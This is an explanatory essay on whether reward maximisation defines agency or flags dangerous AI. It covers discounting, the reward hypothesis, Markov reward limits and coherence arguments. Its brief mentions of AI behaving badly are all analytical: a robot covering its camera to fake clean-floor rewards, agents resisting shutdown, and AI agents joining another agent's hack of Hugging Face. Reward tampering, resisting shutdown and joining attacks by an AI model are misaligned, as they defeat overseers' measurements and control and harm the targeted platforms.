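# Reward maximisation as a definition of agency and as a test for dangerous AI

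## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises reward?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A widespread definition adds that the agent has an objective and acts to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where systems learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, a shorter version of this definition is that an agent is a system that maximises reward.

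Some people define agents as reward maximisers to distinguish them from other things, such as stones and calculators. Others use reward maximisation to identify AI systems that could be dangerous, because they suspect that a machine pursuing a single number will resist anyone who gets in its way. Both uses depend heavily on what "maximises reward" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

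### A robot with two tiles to clean

A cleaning robot on a floor of two tiles, A and B, is a simple example. The robot is the agent, and the floor, with any dirt on it, is the environment. At each step the robot receives an observation, which tells it which tile it is on and whether that tile is dirty. It then takes an action, which can be to move to the other tile, run its brush or wait. After each step the designer's software gives the robot a reward equal to the number of clean tiles. Even in this example, it matters what the designer rewards. If the robot got points for each act of cleaning instead, it could earn more by tipping its dust back onto the floor and sweeping it up again.

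A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, given what it has observed. One policy is to run the brush if the current tile is dirty and otherwise move to the other tile. Suppose both tiles start dirty, the robot starts on A, and clean tiles stay clean. The robot brushes A (one point), moves to B (one point, since A is still clean), brushes B (two points) and collects two points at every step from then on. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, so after four steps it is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6.

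If the robot runs for ever, this sum grows without limit and is no use for comparing policies. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each later reward once more per step. With the discount factor written as γ, the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ = 0.5, two clean tiles for ever are worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 points. Suppose the robot is on a clean tile A while B is dirty. Moving and waiting both earn one point at this step, but moving puts the robot on B, where brushing starts the endless run of two-point steps. Moving is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, while waiting one step and then moving is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. With γ = 0, the two actions would tie at one point. This calculation follows the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the highest total of immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation that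 any available action can give. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, describe the equation as the mathematical backbone of economic optimisation and modern reinforcement learning.

More patient agents have discount factors closer to 1. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, calculate that with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. They also compare an agent that receives 0.9 per step from the start with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then receives 1.0 per step. Their totals are 90 and 36 after 100 steps, and 900 and 936 after 1,000 steps. Which agent gets more reward depends on the period over which it is counted, so "maximises reward" is incomplete unless that period is specified.

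Economists more often speak of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) applies utility functions to whole histories of what happened. The return is then one utility function among many. Another would give 1 to every history in which the floor is clean at six o'clock and 0 to all others. When chance plays a part, the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible histories, weighted by their probabilities.

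### Where the definition comes from

The definition requires both an objective and influence on the world. A falling stone changes whatever it lands on, but it does not qualify because it has no objective. The second requirement excludes systems that have a clear measure of success but only produce an answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually count programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict protein structures as agents, because these programs take no actions beyond predicting and categorising.

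Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) builds its account of the field around the rational agent, which does the right thing. To a first approximation, the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful. The designer defines success with a performance measure, and the agent picks the action that it expects to score best, given what it has observed so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives its score as a number, called the reward, at each step. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, quoted in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising reward.

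Legg and Hutter came to reward through a different problem, how to measure intelligence in arbitrary machines. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter grant that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They are interested in an agent that "has an objective that it actively pursues by interacting with its environment", which closely matches the two-part definition. The agent also needs some way to know its objective. Building the objective in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would assume too much about the agent, so they use a reward signal, much like the treats that a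 trainer gives a dog. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, while in a broad sense it is to do whatever trick the trainer chooses to reward.

Their measure then adds up how well a policy π does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The policy with the highest score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, gives simpler ones higher initial probability, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

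Nobody can build AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that no computer could compute it and that it cannot consider itself as part of its environment, though recent work extends the theory in that direction. Even AIXI earns the most reward only on average, under that weighting, and not in every environment. Real systems fall well short of it, so in ordinary use "maximise" means, more loosely, to choose actions that tend to bring more reward than the alternatives would.

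Legg and Hutter's formula is also an odd basis for a definition of agency, because it scores systems by the reward they collect without separating agents from everything else. They allow π to be any rule that turns a history into a choice of action. Even a program that prints the digits of a fixed number whatever happens gets a score, though presumably a low one.

### Three readings of "it maximises reward"

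Within their framework, Legg and Hutter can simply stipulate that the agent's goal is reward. With an actual machine nobody has that liberty, and the sentence "it maximises reward" can mean any of these:

- On the behavioural reading, the system's behaviour is what maximising some reward would produce.
- On the training reading, a procedure that reinforces rewarded behaviour shaped the system.
- On the motivational reading, the system itself aims at getting reward, so that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

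Suppose that the designer trains the cleaning robot instead of writing its policy by hand. The robot begins with random moves, a camera on the ceiling counts the clean tiles, and the training software strengthens whatever tendencies led to points. In the training room the tiles are white and the dirt is dark, and the robot ends up with a policy of finding dark patches and brushing them. The training reading is true of this robot. So is the behavioural reading, since no other policy would earn more points in that room. Then someone moves the robot to a kitchen where tile A is black and clean, and tile B is white with flour spilt on it. The robot brushes the black tile for ever and leaves the flour alone, at one point per step where two were available. Its training is the same as before, but it no longer behaves as a maximiser of the designer's reward would. (A different reward, say a point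 for each pass of the brush over something dark, would still fit what it does.)

None of this means that the robot aims at points. For a robot that did, clean tiles would be only a means to points. If it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens, and could foresee the effect on the count, it would have good reason to do that instead of cleaning. The trained robot responds to dark patches and would roll past the camera. Levine makes the general point that an agent that learned from a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own effective objective, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training.

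An agent can also fit one reading but not another in other ways. The one-line policy from the two-tile floor earns the highest return possible there, though nobody trained it and nothing in it represents a points total. A robot could also aim at points and score badly because its model of the room is wrong. Levine describes a delivery drone that has a perfectly friendly goal but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination.

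So evidence for one reading may be poor evidence for another. A company's report that it used reinforcement learning shows that the training reading applies, but little else. The behavioural reading can be established by observing behaviour alone. It is related to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The motivational reading is the hardest to establish. I suspect it is also usually the one that frightens people, because the robot at the camera lens is more worrying than the robot confused by a black tile.

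### Six cases

We need cases to test a definition of agency. These six range from something nobody calls an agent to something almost everybody calls one.

- A falling stone. It affects the world, and a determined speaker could say that it "seeks" the ground. Chai and Railton use a similar case, a grain of sand that a current tosses about. A sponge larva may trace much the same path through the water, but the larva is swimming towards light, dodging threats and finding a place to anchor on the reef.
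- A thermostat. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Levine places them at the low end of a scale of agency. Wire a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater and it will chill the room, calling for more as the temperature drops.
- A chess program. Its objective is explicit and it looks many moves ahead, but it acts only on a board. Legg and Hutter give IBM's Deep Blue a very low score for general intelligence, because a change in the rules of chess would make it useless without human help.
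- A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that a person sees next. If its operator measures success by time spent on the platform, Levine notes, content that leaves people angry, anxious or misinformed can score well. A simple recommender can have this effect on millions of people without looking further ahead than the next click.
- A language model that answers one question and stops. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text, and then commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. Benthall and Clark conclude that such chatbots already count as agents under the textbook definition, even though they regard what a chatbot does as pattern matching rather than reasoning towards an outside goal.
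- A language-model agent that works for hours with tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. By Levine's account, the software tasks that such systems complete about half the time had grown by May 2026 to ones that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. The objective need not come from a person, either. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, hundreds of them took up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent.

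### A definition and a warning sign

A definition of agency should include everything that is plainly an agent and exclude things that are not, such as stones. It can include harmless things, since a thermostat may be an agent and perfectly safe. A warning sign of dangerous AI has to be present in most of the systems that could do serious harm and absent from most of the others. It can meet that standard and still be a bad account of what those systems are, just as fever is a useful sign of infection but not a definition of it.

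The two-part definition could be correct and still be a poor test for dangerous AI, because it puts the thermostat in the same class as the language-model agent with a day's work to do, and the test would flag both. Even if the definition is wrong, because the question-answering model meets it and shouldn't, reward maximisation might still be a good warning sign among very capable systems, if the ones that maximise reward turned out to be the ones that cause trouble.

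How dangerous a system is also depends on facts that the definition leaves open. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The drone with the bad map is unsafe even if its goal is good. Chai and Railton say the distinctive risk of agency comes from delegation. People give a system a goal and let it choose the means, because they cannot specify every step in advance and the system may not have time to consult them, as when a driverless car has to swerve. The more choices they leave to the system, the less they control what it does. They have more control over a thermostat, for example, because it can only operate a single switch.

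## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

If some goals can't be captured by any reward, a being could have such a goal and act on it without maximising reward. The reward hypothesis is the claim that there are no such goals. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

A scalar is a single number, so an agent that cares about many things must be able to put them all on one scale. The cumulative sum is called the return, and here it is averaged over chance outcomes. The claim is only that goals can be "well thought of" this way, so a woman who wants to run a marathon need not receive points or think about them. The claim holds for her if some way of assigning points would rank the possible courses of her life in the same order she does.

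The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and if every goal amounts to maximising reward (the reward hypothesis), then anyone who solved reinforcement learning would have solved AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes" (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so Bowling and colleagues start with a definition of goals and work out which goals the hypothesis holds for.

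### From preferences to numbers

They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A history is everything the agent has observed and done, in order. Since an agent rarely controls exactly what will happen, its preferences also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. The agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the histories that policy tends to produce. Someone can therefore prefer six years of medical school on little money to an immediate job. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do.

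This is a strict standard, because a reward might rank the right policy first and still rank the others wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, defend a similar standard. They argue that the best policy is often impossible to find in a complex environment, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which preferences can be represented by numbers. Bowling and colleagues illustrate most of them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

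- Completeness. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Somebody who is equally happy with an apple and a banana meets this condition. Somebody who has no view on how they compare does not.
- Transitivity. If she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, she prefers the apple to the chocolate. Otherwise her preferences could run in a circle.
- Independence. Imagine two coins with the same weighting. Heads wins an apple on one and a banana on the other, while tails wins chocolate on both. If she prefers apples to bananas, she should choose the apple coin, however small the chance of heads.
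- Continuity. If the banana is her second choice, between the apple and the chocolate, then some weighting of a coin makes her indifferent between a banana for certain and a toss for apple or chocolate.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if a utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build the function. Suppose the apple gets 1 and the chocolate gets 0. If she finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana gets 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, as it is with temperature, so 50, 41 and 20 would describe the same preferences as 1, 0.7 and 0. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore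 treats reward as a notation, in which a reward of 7 has meaning only as part of a scheme that represents some preferences.

### Rewards with and without memory

If an agent's preferences over histories meet the four axioms, every history has a utility, and it is easy to turn these utilities into a reward. At each step, pay the agent whatever that step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step (an observation and an action), and h·t is the history with t added at the end. When these rewards are added up, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the utility of the whole history, if the empty history has utility zero. In this sense, any goal that meets the four axioms is a case of maximising reward.

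But this reward depends on everything that has happened. Suppose a man wants exactly one cup of coffee a day, so a day with one cup has utility 1 and any other day has utility 0. His first cup earns a reward of 1, his second −1 and his third 0, though the three cups may be identical. Whoever assigns the rewards has to count the cups, and in general would need a complete record of the past. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward.

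Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, like the cleaning robot's one point per clean tile. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal indifference. Take any step t and two possible continuations, A and B. If t comes first in both cases, the strength of the agent's preference between A and B changes by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on t alone:

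u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Say that t is ten minutes in a queue, A is a film and B is a concert. If a woman prefers the film by 10 units when she can walk straight in, and γ(t) is 0.9, she must prefer it by 9 units when she has to queue first. The axiom allows queueing to weaken her preference but not to reverse it. It is stated in terms of gambles rather than units. With γ(t) = 1, for example, she must be indifferent between a fair coin toss that gives her either "queue, then film" or "concert" and one that gives her either "queue, then concert" or "film".

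Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t now comes first, h is whatever follows, and the empty history has utility 0. One half of the proof takes a line. Let B in the earlier equation be the empty history. Then u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), and r(t) is simply the utility of t on its own. For a history of three steps, the formula gives

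r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. If γ(t) is always 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards. If γ(t) is 0 for some step, rewards after that step don't count, as when a game ends.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had proved a similar theorem from a simpler condition, that the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures. The coffee drinker fails this condition, since whether he wants a cup depends on whether he has already had one. Their version lets the multiplier exceed 1, so a step can make everything after it count for more, not only less.

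### The same thing in both rooms

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction it picks. The difficulty is easier to see in a version with two rooms. A robot alternates between them for ever, pressing a left or a right button in each. Its designer wants it to make the same choice in both rooms and does not mind which. If (left, right) means left in the first room and right in the second, the designer accepts (left, left) and (right, right) and rejects (left, right) and (right, left).

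Suppose that both acceptable policies are optimal under a reward that depends only on the current room and button. Since (left, left) and (right, right) are both optimal, pressing left and pressing right must each be a best action in both rooms. It then makes no difference which button the robot presses in either room, so (left, right) is also optimal.

The weaker requirement that both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones is also impossible to meet. With discount factor γ, a policy that earns a in the first room and b in the second has a return of (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). The returns of (left, left) and (right, right) therefore add up to the same total as those of (left, right) and (right, left), so the policies in one pair cannot both beat the policies in the other.

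A reward with memory solves the problem. The robot remembers which button it pressed last and gets a point whenever it presses the same one again. With γ = 0.5, each acceptable policy earns 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and each unacceptable policy earns nothing. Because the last button is now part of the robot's state, the reward is Markov again. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this kind to temporal indifference. In this example, the robot's ranking of left and right in one room depends on what it did in the other.

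Recording the full history takes a lot of memory, though. With two buttons there are more than a million possible histories of 20 steps, and a designer who wants the robot to remember less has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. The designer could instead reward only pressing left. Skalse and Abate confirm that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But the designer would lose the option of having the robot press right, which would be useful if the left button broke.

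Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. For each set, they used an algorithm that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But random sets of policies are not much like people's goals, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer would be unable to find a suitable reward.

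### Goals that break the other axioms

If a goal breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, no utility function represents the preferences, even over whole histories, so memory does not help express the goal as a reward.

Some values may be incomparable, which would break completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take the point from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and neither may a walk on the beach and breakfast. This is different from indifference. If a judge were indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one, the slightest improvement to either would settle the matter. A judge who cannot compare them may remain torn after the improvement. A reward function has to give both sentences a number, and so it settles a question that the judge has left open. (Some safety researchers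 would like to leave such gaps in an AI system's preferences on purpose, so that people can shut it down more safely.)

A risk-averse person can satisfy all four axioms. Skalse and Abate note that most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, though the gamble is worth more on average. A utility function can represent this preference if it rises more slowly as the sums grow. If utility is the square root of the money, the certain sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707.

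Attitudes to risk are harder to express as a reward when money comes in instalments, because how much a person is willing to gamble may depend on what she has already won. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if the returns of one Markov reward are a function of another's across all conceivable sequences of states and actions, that function can only rescale or shift them, so it cannot capture this kind of attitude to risk. Keeping a running total of the winnings in memory would remove this limitation.

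No similar fix works for the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. In both choices, the options differ only in what happens in 11 cases out of 100. The other 89 cases bring a million either way in the first choice and nothing either way in the second. Under the independence axiom, those 89 cases should not affect which option people prefer, so no utility function fits both preferences.

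Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that people can have a goal without pursuing it well. This is a good answer if people are making a mistake, but it works less well for someone who has seen the arithmetic and still wants the certain million.

Goals that combine several objectives can be hard to express as a single reward. Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the right ranking of policies only if the balance is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three restaurants score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cheapness and taste. If the weights add up to 1, the third restaurant always scores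 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third, even though it is the only one that is tolerable on both counts.

Limits on an average raise a similar problem. A traveller might want as much comfort as possible, provided that her average hotel bill is at most £50. She prefers a plain room at £40 to a good one at £60. But if a coin toss decides whether she gets the room she chose or a bare one at £30, choosing the good room would make her average bill £45, so she switches to it, which violates independence.

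Other goals put one objective strictly above the rest. If a designer deducts a million points when the cleaning robot injures someone, one extra point for cleaning still justifies any added risk of injury below one in a million, and a larger deduction only lowers that threshold. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formulates a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This breaks continuity, because no odds make the agent indifferent between a gamble that risks the unsafe outcome and a safe alternative. The paper builds on work from the 1950s by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, who showed that preferences without continuity correspond to a list of utilities compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. The drawback is that a robot with this goal will never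 clean if cleaning is even slightly riskier than standing still.

Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, a designer could list the places the agent can't return from and attach a penalty to each, but no single ordinary reward expresses the goal in every environment. The obstacle comes from treating a goal as a preference over histories, because a history records where the agent went but not where it could have gone.

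### Are such beings agents?

A being with any of these goals can still have an objective and act to achieve it, which is all that the two-part definition of an agent requires. The robot that puts safety first may plan its route carefully, and the judge who cannot rank justice against mercy still has reasons for the sentence he passes. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have no single primary objective, only drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which dominate at different times. If they are right, animals, the most familiar agents, may not be maximising one reward.

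Even if a rational agent must satisfy the axioms, as some argue, an irrational agent is still an agent. A defender of the hypothesis could instead narrow the meaning of "goal". Bowling and colleagues lean this way when they say that maximising one reward within limits on others does not always respect their notion of "goals and purposes". Narrowing the meaning protects the hypothesis but makes it less useful for defining agency, because the traveller still chooses hotels whether or not anyone says she has a goal.

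The opposite approach keeps the wide meaning of "goal" and broadens what counts as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards made up of several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which would cover the robot in the two rooms. Abel and Ho compare ten alternatives to the ordinary Markov reward, including ranked objectives, limits and formulas about the order of events, and judge that eight of them can express more. They suspect that every account of goals comes down to preferences of some kind. On that view, preferences are more basic to agency than rewards, and a single reward is a convenient way to write some of them down.

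### Is reward enough for intelligence?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. On their account, a squirrel that seeks as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with rivals, so one objective calls for all of these abilities. Language and perception would likewise not need objectives of their own, such as parsing sentences or picking out objects. In a discussion published by AIhub, an interviewer put it to Sutton that an agent attempting to maximise reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent, and Sutton answered that this was "not unfair".

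This claim does not depend on the reward hypothesis, because a single well-chosen reward might produce great intelligence even if many other goals could not be expressed as rewards. Singh and Precup also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, published the same year, which proves that some tasks have no Markov reward.

Vamplew and colleagues, replying to Silver and colleagues, accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language use. They doubt that it accounts for the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also doubt that it is enough for adapting to new goals. An agent that receives only a total reward cannot tell how much of it came from speed and how much from safety, so it has little information to use when the priorities change. If it received a separate reward for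 each, it could learn about both in advance.

Silver and his co-authors described maximising a single reward as the general problem and pursuing several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, because a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, building it that way would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

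Their evidence from biology can support either side. By their own account, evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, and it has produced intelligent animals, which somewhat supports the idea that a single measure can be enough. But these animals pursue food, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. So even if one measure is enough to produce intelligence, the result may be a creature that does not aim at that measure.

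Later criticism varies in strength. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains even knowledge and learning. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues credit the original reward hypothesis with many of reinforcement learning's successes. They ask only that researchers know which axioms they accept when they write down a reward, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

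Language models learn much of their language by predicting text, before anyone rewards their answers. This complicates the claim by Silver and his co-authors that reward is enough, but does not refute it, because they do not claim that reward is necessary. It is hard to say what would refute them, since if a reward-maximising system failed to become intelligent, they could always reply that its environment had been too simple.

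## Does every system maximise some reward?

Some agents may have goals that no reward can express. On the behavioural reading, the definition fails to exclude systems that aren't agents. "It maximises reward" then only means that a system behaves as a maximiser of some reward would, and a reward can be written to fit any behaviour.

### How to write a reward for anything

Take any policy. Call the history so far h and the next action a, and define the reward as

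r(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns a point at every step, which is the maximum possible. A policy that acts differently misses a point each time it does. The original policy therefore maximises this reward, whatever it does.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applies this construction to a robot that does nothing but twitch. If the robot jerks its left arm at noon and its right leg a second later, the reward function gives it one point for each movement made at that time. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes the result as a creature that just wants to make the right twitch in each situation, with no regard for what happens next. The robot gets the maximum reward, but nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything.

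It is even easier to find a reward that the stone maximises. If the stone can only fall, falling gets both the highest and the lowest possible return under every reward. If we pretend that it could also hover, a reward of one point for each moment of falling makes falling the best option.

The formula needs a small change for policies that can end the game. A policy that runs a machine for ten steps and switches it off at the eleventh earns 11 points. A policy that leaves the machine on misses the eleventh point, but it can then do whatever the original policy would have done in that situation, and two steps later it has 12 points. Giving no reward after the first departure from the original policy solves this.

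*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses a similar construction as grounds for optimism. It proposes learning a reward from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. To show that a suitable reward exists, the paper takes the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should. As long as H is not empty, there is a reward whose optimal policies produce only histories in H. The proof is sound, but it would work equally well if H contained all the histories in which the agent causes some particular harm, and it doesn't show how hard the right reward is to find.

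An even simpler reward, zero for everything, also fits every policy, because all policies then receive the same total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, study how to infer a reward from behaviour. They characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and the zero reward is always among them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such rewards silly and explains that Ng and Russell have to choose among the candidates, since a useful reward should clearly separate the observed policy from others. But the tailored reward r separates them perfectly, so every policy still maximises some reward even when constant rewards are excluded.

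Every behaviour maximises some reward, even though some goals cannot be expressed as one. These claims are compatible because they use different standards. A reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies as the goal does, but to fit a behaviour it only has to rank that behaviour highest. For example, a judge who cannot rank justice against mercy still passes some sentence in each case, and r rewards exactly those sentences.

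### The coherence argument

If r is allowed, "this system maximises a reward" means no more than "this system does what it does". Yet many people who worry about AI have treated maximisation as something that distinguishes advanced systems from crude ones. They usually rely on a coherence argument, of which Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a standard version. It has three steps:

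1. If an agent's choices do not maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility.

Many writers then add that an agent of this kind will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

The first step rests on examples called money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the prestige is worth more to her than the extra $500. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the prestige, so her preferences form a cycle.

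The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. She pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and then the associate post for the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

If she knew about all three offers, she could escape by thinking ahead. She would see that the second swap leads to the third, which would return her to her original contract with less money. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she would stop after the first swap.

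Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her contract as it is and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. Working backwards, she sees that at the last offer she would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20. She could have kept her contract without paying by refusing all three offers.

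### What the argument fails to exclude

Shah objects that none of this rules out any behaviour, because if preferences can be about whole histories, any series of trades might be the one someone most prefers. Grace illustrates his point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started, with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. The academic could likewise have wanted to spend an afternoon swapping contracts.

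Even the twitching robot then counts as maximising expected utility. The third step of the argument is true of the robot, but the robot does not gather resources or defend itself, so those dangers do not follow from maximisation alone. According to Shah, they would not follow even if the robot were more intelligent, because it could in principle contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on how it moves.

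He also asks what would be left of the argument in a world without chance. The axioms about gambles would not apply, and the main requirement left would be transitivity, which means that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. It would be very strange if one could deduce a threat to humanity from that requirement.

Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems. He objects only to deriving this conclusion from the mathematics of rational choice, without any premise about what people want from AI or how they train it.

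Yudkowsky has answered that training would eliminate the strange preferences. Reinforcement learning almost always grades later outcomes, so a policy that goes round in circles scores worse than one that doesn't, and living things face similar pressure. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to have preferences about outcomes. But it assumes that training rewards outcomes, which is the kind of extra premise Shah asks for, and that premise comes from the practice of AI rather than from a theorem.

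One contributor to the debate imagines teenagers in a classroom playing with a pretend stock market, who care only about making the prices match numbers they find funny. They would pass up easy profits without losing anything they want. Another contributor replies that these players would soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to those who trade for profit. Both are right, but the second point holds only in a competition where money decides who stays in the game.

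### A force towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that this doesn't make the coherence argument useless, because the argument might still change how likely different behaviours are. She mainly argues that looking coherent is different from being coherent.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership provided. An outsider could suppose that the program simply likes accepting offers, in which case nothing has gone wrong. But if it prefers both a better membership and saving money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason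 to do so.

The pressure could also come from designers who want a less wasteful product, or from competition with more coherent systems. Grace expects a system that becomes more coherent under such pressure to keep preferences close to its original ones. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also stop undoing its own work, as a company might if it stopped replacing its chief executive every few months with someone who had different plans. So Grace thinks more coherent systems will usually be more goal-directed too.

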